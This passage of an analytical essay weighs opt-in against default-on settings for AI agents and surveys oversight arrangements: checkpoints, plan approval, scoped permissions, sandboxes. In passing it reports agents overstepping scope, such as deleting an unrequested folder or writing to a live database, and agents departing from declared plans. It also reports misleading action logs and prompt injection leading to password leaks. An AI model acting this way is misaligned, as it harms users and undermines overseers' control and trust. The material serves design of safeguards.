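This is the average net benefit to the users whose setting depends on the default. In the example, these users are the 54 in every 100 who gain and the 28 who lose. The other 18 don't affect the comparison because they would reach the right setting under either default.

### Which disagreements change the answer

Each row below the first changes one number and leaves the others as they were.

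| Change to the example | Lead of default-on | Most third-party harm it can bear |
|---|---|---|
| None | $21.40 | $26.10 |
| No losers switch the feature off | $19.00 | $20.21 |
| Half of the gainers opt in, not a tenth | $9.40 | $16.21 |
| 30% of users gain, not 60% | $3.70 | $4.87 |
| Each gainer gets $10, not $50 | −$0.20 | None |
| Each loser loses $100, not $20 | −$1.00 | None |

The comparison depends far more on how many people gain, and how much, than on whether dissatisfied users can find the off switch. Even if none of them find it, default-on is still better with up to about $20 of harm. If only 30% gain, however, the $5 of harm that was easily outweighed before is slightly too much, and if the gain is $10, default-on is worse even with no harm to outsiders. The evidence on these gains is weak, since most of it measures programmers' output and much of it comes from people who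 chose the tool.

People who opt in may also gain more than others would. Suppose the 10% of gainers who switch the feature on get $200 a year each and the rest get about $33, keeping the average at $50. Opt-in then delivers 40% of the possible gains with only 6% of users running the feature. Default-on's lead falls to $12.40, and it stays ahead only if the harm is below about $15.

Telling people about the switch may not change much, so critics may still have to choose between the two defaults. Carroll and colleagues examined a pension survey sent to 1,503 employees who had not joined their company's plan. Over the next four months, 3.3% of those who answered it enrolled, compared with 3.7% of those who didn't. The researchers think most of those who didn't answer never read the survey.

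Defenders of opt-in argue that people who switch an agent on will watch it more carefully, but this would make little difference in this example because opt-in has so few active users. Even if those users' agents caused no harm, default-on could cause about $24.30 of harm per active user without being the worse choice. The comparison depends on how carefully the other 82 people would supervise an agent they hadn't asked for.

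A small disagreement about the chance of a rare accident can change which default is better. If the accident would do $500,000 of damage, the two defaults cost the same when its chance is about 1 in 19,000 a year. Someone who puts the chance at 1 in 10,000 should therefore prefer opt-in, while someone who puts it at 1 in 20,000 but agrees about everything else should prefer default-on.

### Reading, drafting, sending, buying and deleting

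Adding up the costs and benefits of a whole assistant can hide a part that does more harm than good. Suppose drafting provides $40 of each gainer's $50 benefit and automatic sending provides the other $10, while each loser's $20 loss comes entirely from messages the assistant shouldn't have sent. If users switch each part on or off at the same rates as before, having drafting on by default is worth $21.60 more per user than having it off. Having sending on by default is worth 20 cents less per user than having it off, even before counting the harm to recipients. A maker who considers only the total would turn both on by default, though it would be better to turn on only drafting.

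Each type of action should therefore have its own calculation. The defaults in the last column below are judgements based on the kind of damage each action can do, not on measurements.

| Action | Cost of a mistake | Can it be undone? | Better default |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading | Exposes private messages, including other people's | Not once the data have leaked | On for what the task needs, with no route for data to leave |
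| Drafting | A moment to discard a bad draft | Yes | On |
| Sending | Offence, a false promise or a leaked secret | No | Off |
| Buying | The price, or the trouble of a return | Often | Off until the user sets a spending limit |
| Deleting | Anything from nothing to an irreplaceable file | Only if a copy survives | On if items go to a recoverable bin, otherwise off |

Reading exposes the agent to prompt injection, even though it looks like the safest of the five because it changes nothing. An injected instruction may lead an assistant that can only write drafts to produce a strange draft, but it may lead one that can also send messages to give away a password. A maker who later adds sending should therefore reconsider the assistant's default for reading.

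The risk of sending messages also varies. An office-closure notice that the user wrote herself is unlikely to hurt anyone, so a maker could reasonably make it easier to enable than replies that the agent writes to strangers.

The maker can limit the damage from an agent's purchases in advance. A cap of $30 a month means the agent can't spend more than $360 a year by mistake, but no similar cap exists for the damage a badly judged email can do. People also differ widely in what they would let an agent buy. In Carroll and colleagues' model, large differences like these, combined with procrastination, are a reason to set no default and ask users to choose.

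A maker can sometimes make an agent's mistakes less harmful instead of changing the default. For example, if deleted messages stay in a bin for 30 days, a user who notices a mistaken deletion in time can undo it in a few minutes. The same mistake in a shared folder may do a colleague much more harm, because she may not know there is an agent and so has no reason to check the bin.

### What the calculation leaves out

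Adding up everyone's gains and losses treats a dollar saved by the user as offsetting a dollar lost by her supplier. In the first version of the example, the people who benefit from default-on gain enough to compensate everyone who loses, but nothing in a settings page requires them to. The 28 users who lose out and never switch the feature off may also be the least confident, the people critics of opt-in want to help.

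The calculation also ignores consent, since a user who gains $50 counts the same whether or not she agreed to the agent. In Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, a reviewer of Sunstein's book *Risk and Reason* makes a similar complaint about cost-benefit analysis in general, arguing that totals of risks, costs and benefits can't by themselves settle whether society should drop a safety rule, such as a requirement for child car seats.

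Averages also obscure the risk of catastrophe. Sunstein (2003), in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, compares a certain loss of $20 with a 1% chance of losing $1,980. Most people would accept the certain loss, although it is 20 cents worse on average, for the same reason they buy insurance.

The difference is much larger for a product with many users. Suppose ten million people have the email program and 8.8 million of them run the assistant, each with a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of causing $50,000 of damage. If the accidents are independent, there will be about 880 a year, costing $44 million, which a large company could plan for and insure. If a single fault makes every copy fail at once, most years will have no accidents, but the bad year will cost $440 billion. The expected harm is $5 a year per active user in both cases, but the second is far worse because no company could pay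 for the damage and many victims would get nothing.

The chance of a rare accident is also the number a maker is least likely to know. To be 95% confident that it is below 1 in 19,000, the break-even point for damage of $500,000, a maker would need to observe about 57,000 active users for a year without an accident, and to know that none went unreported. The maker of a new feature has far less evidence than that, so it can make the calculation favor either default by adjusting its guess about the chance of an accident.

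### Whether caution has victims

One response to numbers this uncertain is to keep a feature off until somebody shows that it is safe. This is a version of the precautionary principle from environmental law. The principle's strong form, which a meeting of environmentalists at Wingspread, Wisconsin, recommended in 1998, puts the burden of proof on whoever proposes a risky activity. The weak form only allows governments to act without waiting for proof of harm, and the Rio Declaration of 1992 limits this to cost-effective measures.

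Sunstein accepts the weak form but rejects the strong one because it "leads in no direction at all". A country that gives up nuclear power to avoid an accident may burn more coal, which also kills people. The strong form forbids both using nuclear power and giving it up, since each carries a risk. Sunstein thinks it seems to offer guidance only because people notice some risks and overlook others. One reason is loss aversion, the tendency to mind a loss more than missing an equal gain. People also tend to overlook a rule's effects beyond the danger it suppresses.

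Defaults for agents can easily be too permissive or too restrictive. An assistant that is off can't send an offensive email, but it also can't tell a shop owner that a supplier's recall notice for a faulty heater is sitting unread among 300 other messages. If the heater starts a fire, people are unlikely to blame the default. A tedious safeguard can also drive a programmer to use bypass mode, which creates risks that the safeguard's designers weren't looking for.

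This is a good argument against keeping every autonomy feature off until its maker has proved it safe, but it is weaker against ordinary opt-in. Sunstein's examples mostly involve serious dangers on both sides. Leaving an email assistant off usually wastes time, while a mistaken message may hurt somebody who gained nothing from the feature. A maker can care more about the second kind of loss without contradicting itself. Opt-in also lets the shop owner switch the assistant on tomorrow, although he may never think of it, whereas a household can't opt out of a ban on nuclear power.

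Sunstein praises one official version of the precautionary principle. In 2000, the European Commission said that precautions should be proportionate and based on the costs and benefits of both acting and not acting. For agents, that would mean choosing the defaults for drafting and sending separately, and stating what people are expected to lose when each default leaves them without help.

### Irreversible harm and reversible settings

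Defenders of caution can reply that the two kinds of mistake aren't equally easy to correct. A maker that leaves an agent's email sending off by default this year can turn it on next year, but it can't take back emails already sent. *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm* (Sunstein, 2008) traces this reasoning to the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher. Their 1974 example was the choice of whether to cut down a redwood forest before anyone knew how much people would value it. Nobody can restore the forest once it is cut down, so keeping it has an extra benefit, known as option value, because it leaves the choice open until better information arrives.

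Fisher later named three conditions for option value: the costs and benefits are uncertain, the uncertainty is likely to shrink with time, and at least one of the choices is irreversible. Sunstein (2018), in *Irreparability as Irreversibility*, describes the resulting policy as paying a premium to preserve the status quo while information comes in.

New agent features clearly meet the first two conditions. Whether they meet the third depends on what "irreversible" means, and Sunstein separates two senses. In the first, a harm is irreversible if nobody can repair it, as with a sent email. This mainly makes the harm more serious, so the calculation can include it as a higher figure for the damage. In the second, a decision is irreversible if the person who made it can't change course later. Option value depends on this second sense, and a maker can often change a default with a software update.

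Another invented example shows how much this matters. Suppose there is an 80% chance that third-party harm in the earlier example is $5 per active user and a 20% chance that it is $50, and that one year's experience will show which. The expected harm is $14, so default-on seems better. The maker has three plans to choose from:

| Plan | Average advantage over permanent opt-in, per user over four years |
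|---|---|
| Turn the feature on now and never change it | $39.68 |
| Stay opt-in for a year, then turn it on only if the harm is $5 | $41.52 |
| Turn it on now, then turn it off after a year if the harm is $50 | $51.44 |

Waiting is better than a permanent launch, as Arrow and Fisher's argument implies, but a launch that the maker can reverse is better than both. Outsiders still bear the harm of a reversible launch in the first year, while the maker learns. Its advantage also depends on a full launch being the only way to learn quickly. If a year of opt-in taught the maker nothing about typical users, waiting would be worth less than the table shows.

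Companies may not reverse a default as readily as the third plan requires. Apple and Google took years to tighten the loose data settings on early smartphones. Once users have built their working day around an agent and its maker depends on the revenue, switching it off will hurt both. Switching it off also won't undo some harms, such as a leaked customer list. A maker that wants to rely on reversibility could commit in advance to returning to opt-in if harm reaches a set level.

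Caution also causes irreversible losses. Sunstein points out that every loss is irreversible in the sense that time passes, and a user who spent a year answering routine mail doesn't get those hours back. The two defaults should therefore be compared by the size of their permanent losses.

Some losses can't sensibly be put on the same scale. Sunstein argues that when people mourn an extinct species, they mean that something unique is gone and no sum of money can replace it. He doesn't think such things are infinitely valuable, and a maker can't work out from this how much convenience to give up for them. But a user whose agent has permanently deleted her late father's letters has lost something of this kind, and pricing the letters at $500 to fit them into the calculation would misrepresent her loss.

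## Arrangements between opt-in and default-on

The maker of a shop owner's email assistant has options between leaving it off until the owner finds the setting and letting it act freely from the first day. The maker can ask the owner to choose at the start, let the assistant act alone only when the owner can undo the result, or have it check with the owner at a few points instead of at every step. The table shows how seven such arrangements might work and which argument against conservative defaults each one mainly addresses.

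| Arrangement | In the email assistant | Argument it mainly answers |
|---|---|---|
| Active choice | Setup doesn't finish until the user picks "on" or "off" | Sophisticated users, paternalism |
| Default by reversibility | It archives and drafts alone but asks before sending | Unused capability |
| Plan approval | It shows a plan for clearing the backlog, then carries it out | Unread prompts |
| Chosen checkpoints | It stops for a check after 10 replies, then after 50 | Unread prompts |
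| Limited permission | It may write to one supplier without asking | Unread prompts, paternalism |
| Sandbox | It works on a copy of the mailbox | Unused capability, unread prompts |
| Earned autonomy | It sends routine replies alone once it has a good record | Sophisticated users |

### Asking the user at first use

Under active choice, the programmer and the shop owner see the same question, and nobody misses a feature because they never found the setting. The maker also leaves the decision to them, although Sunstein would call it paternalistic to ask them if they would rather not answer.

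Yan's experiment of August 2026 offers some indirect evidence on how people answer such questions. In it, a simulated assistant attempted seven actions beyond its tasks. One group of people approved every action, and another first wrote "allow", "ask" or "never" rules. For a third group, a model reviewed the actions first and passed some of them to the user.

| | Approved every action | Model reviewed first | Wrote rules |
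|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Overreach blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Time spent, including writing rules | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |

The people who wrote their own rules blocked the least overreach. After statistical adjustment, their blocking rate was 20 percentage points lower than that of the group that had to approve each action (95% confidence interval 8 to 32) and 14.5 points lower than that of the group with automated review (3 to 26). The difference from automated review was no longer statistically significant after Yan corrected for multiple comparisons. Writing rules did not reliably save time compared with approving each action.

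Nearly all the lost protection came from how users answered the prompts. The rules automatically allowed 15 of the group's 245 overreaching actions and blocked 31. Because most of the rules were "ask", the other 199 went back to the users as prompts, and the users approved 133 of them. If they had refused as often as the group that saw every action, the rules and the users together would have blocked about 61% of all overreach, slightly more than that group did.

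Of the 35 rule-writers, including the ten who had forbidden access to private data, 19 let the assistant read private messages, compared with 12 of the 34 who were asked to approve every action. The result therefore can't be explained by the fact that wary users who chose "never" were not prompted.

Yan's explanation is that people knew they wanted a say but wouldn't commit to a general rule. Choosing "ask" settles nothing in advance, though it looks like a careful compromise between "allow" and "never". Broad categories made commitment harder, since forbidding all spending would also have stopped the assistant from booking the airport ride that users had requested. That can't be the whole reason, because 23 of the 35 also chose "ask" for private data, where "never" would have blocked only overreach, although they couldn't have known that when they wrote the rule. The experiment doesn't show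 why people then approved so much when prompted.

After the first round of recruitment, Yan added people to the rule-writing group only, so not everyone was randomly assigned. The extra recruits don't account for the result, because the gap between rule-writing and per-action approval was 25 points among the first-round participants, 16 of whom wrote rules.

The automated reviewer in this experiment also differed from Claude Code's auto mode, which can block an action itself. Yan's model could only allow an action or refer it to the user. It referred all seven overreaching actions, so users still decided whether to allow each one. The result therefore provides little evidence about how written rules compare with a reviewer that can block actions on its own.

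If a setup screen offers "ask me each time", most people will probably pick it, and the maker will then have to send them the prompts that critics complain about. Yan suggests showing users examples of the actions they would have to approve, with an estimate of how often they would be asked. Offering only "on" and "off" would force a real decision, but users would have to make it before they had seen the agent work. It might be better to ask them after a week in which the agent has only left drafts in a folder.

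### Acting alone where mistakes can be undone

A developer can let an agent act alone by default and require approval only when the user couldn't reverse a mistake. Users then get much of the benefit on the first day without having to find a setting, and the few remaining prompts concern actions worth checking.

For reversible actions, Yan proposes replacing the prompt with a short countdown during which the user can cancel. The agent then doesn't have to wait for her to respond. But if she isn't looking, the action goes ahead, so a countdown is a poor safeguard for actions she can't undo.

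The software has to recognise which actions are reversible, which is difficult. Agents often use outside developers' tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way of connecting them, and no central authority checks that a tool's description is complete. Yan had Claude Sonnet 5 sort 100 unfamiliar tools by what they could do. Its labels matched those of human annotators on the main type of action for 90% of the tools, but on the full set of actions for only 69%. In a simulation where the user had forbidden a type of action, the sorting let through 14% of the tools that should have been blocked and blocked 4% of the others.

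The tools included many deliberately hard cases, so everyday error rates may be lower. Even a perfect description of a tool wouldn't be enough, because the same file-editing tool can correct a typo or overwrite a year's accounts. A safe default would have to depend on both the tool and what the agent is about to do with it.

### Approving a plan

A user can approve one plan that covers 60 actions instead of approving each one. Devin, a coding agent, shows its plan before starting and asks for another review when the code is ready. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans they see, so they evidently give plans some thought.

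A plan also exposes misunderstandings before they do damage. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* cites experiments in which letting agents ask about gaps in their instructions raised success on coding tasks by up to 74%. A user who asks an assistant to "clean up" her inbox would probably rather explain what she means before it starts than afterward.

Approving a plan protects the user only if the agent then follows it. *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?* (2026) describes agents that write a plan and pass it to a general-purpose program to carry out. Nothing forces that program to follow the plan, so the agent can declare one approach and take another. A maker who relies on plan approval therefore needs a separate check that compares each action with the plan, and must decide what happens if the plan proves wrong partway through. If the agent has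 to get approval for every small change, the user faces repeated prompts again.

### Checking at chosen points

In *When Should Users Check?* (2025), Zhou, Roy and colleagues look for the best moments to interrupt an agent during a long task. They first watched eight people use Manus, ChatGPT Agent and Browser Use. Seven disliked having to wait until the end to check the work. When the result was wrong, most looked through the steps from the beginning to find the first mistake, told the agent how to fix it, and waited while it redid everything after that point. The agent's log was often misleading. In one case it recorded a click on 4 July when the screenshot showed 9 July.

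The researchers built a model that weighs the time a check takes against the time it may save. A simplified version shows the idea. Let *p* be the chance that the agent gets a step right, *n* the number of steps, *r* the time each step takes, and *c* the time the user needs for a check. After step *k*, the chance that something has gone wrong is 1 − *p*ᵏ. Catching the mistake then means the agent doesn't have to run the remaining *n* − *k* steps twice. The check saves time on average if

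(1 − *p*ᵏ)(*n* − *k*)*r* > *c*

Suppose a task has ten steps of ten seconds each, and a check halfway through takes five seconds. If the agent gets 90% of steps right, the check saves about 20 seconds, so it is worth making. If the agent gets 99% right, the check saves only about 2.5 seconds and isn't worth making. The full model also includes the time people spend searching for the mistake, and each step can have a different chance of failure.

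Zhou and colleagues then tested their schedule with 48 people, who supervised a simulated agent as it shopped, edited images and played a cooking video game. Each person did each kind of task once with the scheduled checks and once with a check only at the end. The scheduled checks cut the average time by 13.5%, from 265 to 229 seconds, and 81% of participants preferred them. They reduced the time by about 29% when the agent went wrong early, but increased it by 4.5% when the agent went wrong late.

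The study supports a few well-placed checks over a single check at the end. It doesn't show that they are better than approving every step, since nobody in the main experiment worked that way. The agent also made a mistake in six of each participant's seven runs. With a more reliable agent, the checks would more often find nothing and only add time.

Most participants thought the checks helped to prevent harmful errors, but the experiment didn't measure this. A schedule that minimises time could still allow harm, because it would let an assistant send a message to a stranger unchecked if it usually gets such messages right. Zhou and colleagues suggest adding compulsory checks before high-stakes actions, however accurate the agent is.

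### Permissions limited to a folder or recipient

An "always allow" button can cover far more than the user intends. If she lets an agent search her sales folder, the same permission may let it search the whole computer next week. *Options, Not Clicks* (Li, Khabra and colleagues, 2026) describes ConLeash, a program that sits between an agent and its tools and offers narrower permissions. A user might allow the agent to attach files from one folder to emails addressed to one customer.

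ConLeash describes each request by the source, destination and sensitivity of the data, and by what the action does to them. It allows a later action without a prompt only if an earlier permission was at least as broad in all four respects. After a user has approved searches of the sales folder, for example, another search there goes ahead, but a search of her home directory brings a new prompt. Users can also write absolute prohibitions in ordinary language, and these override every permission.

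Li and colleagues compared ConLeash with ordinary "allow once" and "always allow" buttons in a study of 16 people, most of whom used AI agents at least weekly. Participants worked through six recorded tasks, three with each interface, and in four of the six the agent went beyond the original request. They gave lasting permission in 46.3% of their decisions with ConLeash and 13.3% with the ordinary buttons. Fifteen participants preferred ConLeash, and one had no preference.

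A limited permission is safer than a blanket one in that an agent has to ask again before doing anything the permission doesn't cover. But Li and colleagues infer the gain in safety from this design and don't report whether participants refused more of the harmful actions. Only three of the 16 participants said they normally read prompts carefully, and even a well-timed prompt doesn't protect people who click "allow" without reading it.

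These users were much more willing to make lasting decisions than Yan's, who settled only 26 of their 140 rules in advance. The two groups differed, and the figures count different things, but one likely reason is that ConLeash offered a narrow permission just after the agent had made a specific request, whereas Yan asked for general rules before the agent had done anything. It is easier to decide whether an agent may email a particular brochure to a particular customer than whether it may send things in general.

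ConLeash also did well on 50 sessions of real work supplied by six developers at two companies. Of the 1,435 tool calls in those sessions, 291 went beyond what the user had approved. ConLeash flagged 278 of them, Claude Code's auto mode stopped six, and a standing "always allow" stopped none. The test favours ConLeash because its designers used their own definition of going too far, and many of the 291 actions may have been harmless. Li and colleagues acknowledge that auto mode has a different purpose, judging whether an action is dangerous in itself. Still, auto mode allowed the agent to delete a folder in a project the user hadn't asked it to touch.

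The 278 flagged actions amount to between five and six prompts per session, few enough that people might read them. A language model takes nearly five seconds to classify each action, although the researchers expect to avoid most of this delay by storing earlier results. ConLeash enforced 45 of the 48 prohibitions that participants wrote, but couldn't interpret vague ones such as "don't touch my photos".

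### Freedom inside a sandbox

With a sandbox, the user doesn't have to predict which actions will be dangerous or approve them one by one. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* cites Anthropic's figures showing that letting Claude Code act freely inside a sandbox reduced its approval prompts by 84%. Sandboxing addresses the complaint about prompts better than any arrangement that still depends on the user's attention.

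A sandbox works best when the agent can do the whole job inside it. A programmer can give the agent a copy of her project and inspect the result, but an agent can't answer a supplier without sending a message out of the sandbox. For email, a sandbox amounts to a folder of drafts, and someone still has to decide which ones to send.

A badly drawn boundary can also be worse than none if people trust it. The same survey attributes the loss of SaaStr's database to a sandbox that let Replit's agent write to live data during development. The shop owner couldn't be expected to notice such a mistake, so the maker has to set the boundary correctly.

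### Which arrangements products use

*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* compares research with practice, covering 59 academic papers and 21 products up to April 2026. It sorts their safeguards into five types, and a product can have several.

| Safeguard | Papers | Products |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on tools, files or networks, including sandboxes | 4 | 16 |
| Approval while the agent works | 5 | 15 |
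| Written rules | 13 | 14 |
| Labels marking data or tools as trusted | 8 | 0 |
| Automatic checks against the user's stated request | 5 | 0 |

Most products already combine several safeguards rather than rely on a single switch, but more carefully designed arrangements are rare. For example, no product in the survey had adopted RTBAS, a published system that requests confirmation only for risky actions. In controlled tests, RTBAS stopped every targeted attack while reducing the agent's usefulness by 2%.

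The zero in the last row is hard to reconcile with auto mode. When Anthropic released auto mode in March 2026, it already used a model to judge whether users had authorised an action, and it has since become a default. The three people who wrote the survey also helped to build ConLeash and argue that people must stay involved in security decisions, so they have some interest in finding that the industry agrees with them.

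*How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026), a review of 21 papers and open-source systems, finds that commercial agents tend to offer AI review as the only alternative to constant permission requests, and that users can't always control that review. It urges companies to develop options that need little effort from users but enforce their limits reliably.

Products that offer written rules best protect people with technical skills. An ordinary user can write instructions in plain English, but in products such as Cursor these work only if the model follows them. Rules that separate software enforces usually require a configuration file or some programming. Limited permissions could therefore reproduce the inequality that critics see in opt-in, unless a maker offers them as choices as simple as "only this customer".

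### Autonomy that widens with experience

One participant in Zhou and colleagues' study wanted to supervise agents as an employer might supervise a new employee, checking the work at every stage at first and later looking only at the finished result. The researchers' model could do this by raising its estimate of the agent's accuracy after each success, lowering it after each mistake, and scheduling checks accordingly, but they haven't tested this.

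This would help the shop owner, since his assistant could offer to do more without him having to open a settings page. It might also correct his impressions of how much checking a task needs. Participants in the checkpoint study thought shopping was easy and needed little checking, although agents often failed at it.

However, a good record is weak evidence about rare accidents. If the assistant has sent 200 messages without a mistake, the owner can be 95% confident only that its error rate is below about 1.5%. That may be good enough for acknowledging orders, but not for messages that could drive away his largest customer. The record also loses some of its value whenever the maker replaces the underlying model.

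The definition of success also matters, because if the assistant gains freedom each time its user clicks "allow", a tired user will give it freedom fastest. For this reason, Salerno and colleagues warn against treating such clicks as preferences. Yan proposes that software detect repeated approvals and suggest a narrow rule, such as always allowing messages to one recipient, which the user must then confirm.

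An agent should also be able to lose permissions it has gained. In most products, permissions only grow during use, and *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* names only two that support narrowing them: Cursor, through its administrator settings, and OpenClaw. A shop owner who approves one supplier at a time could end the year with an assistant that is allowed to write to nearly all of his suppliers, without ever having decided to give it such broad permission.

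The laboratory studies were too short to show how these arrangements work over months of use. Yan's sessions lasted about 11 minutes, Zhou and colleagues' about 15, and Li and colleagues' about an hour. Over several months, the time people spend writing rules might prove worthwhile, but they might also forget what they had allowed, or start clicking through checkpoints they read carefully on the first day. To find out, a maker would have to randomly assign new users to different arrangements, follow them for months, and occasionally insert a harmless test action to see whether users still stop it.
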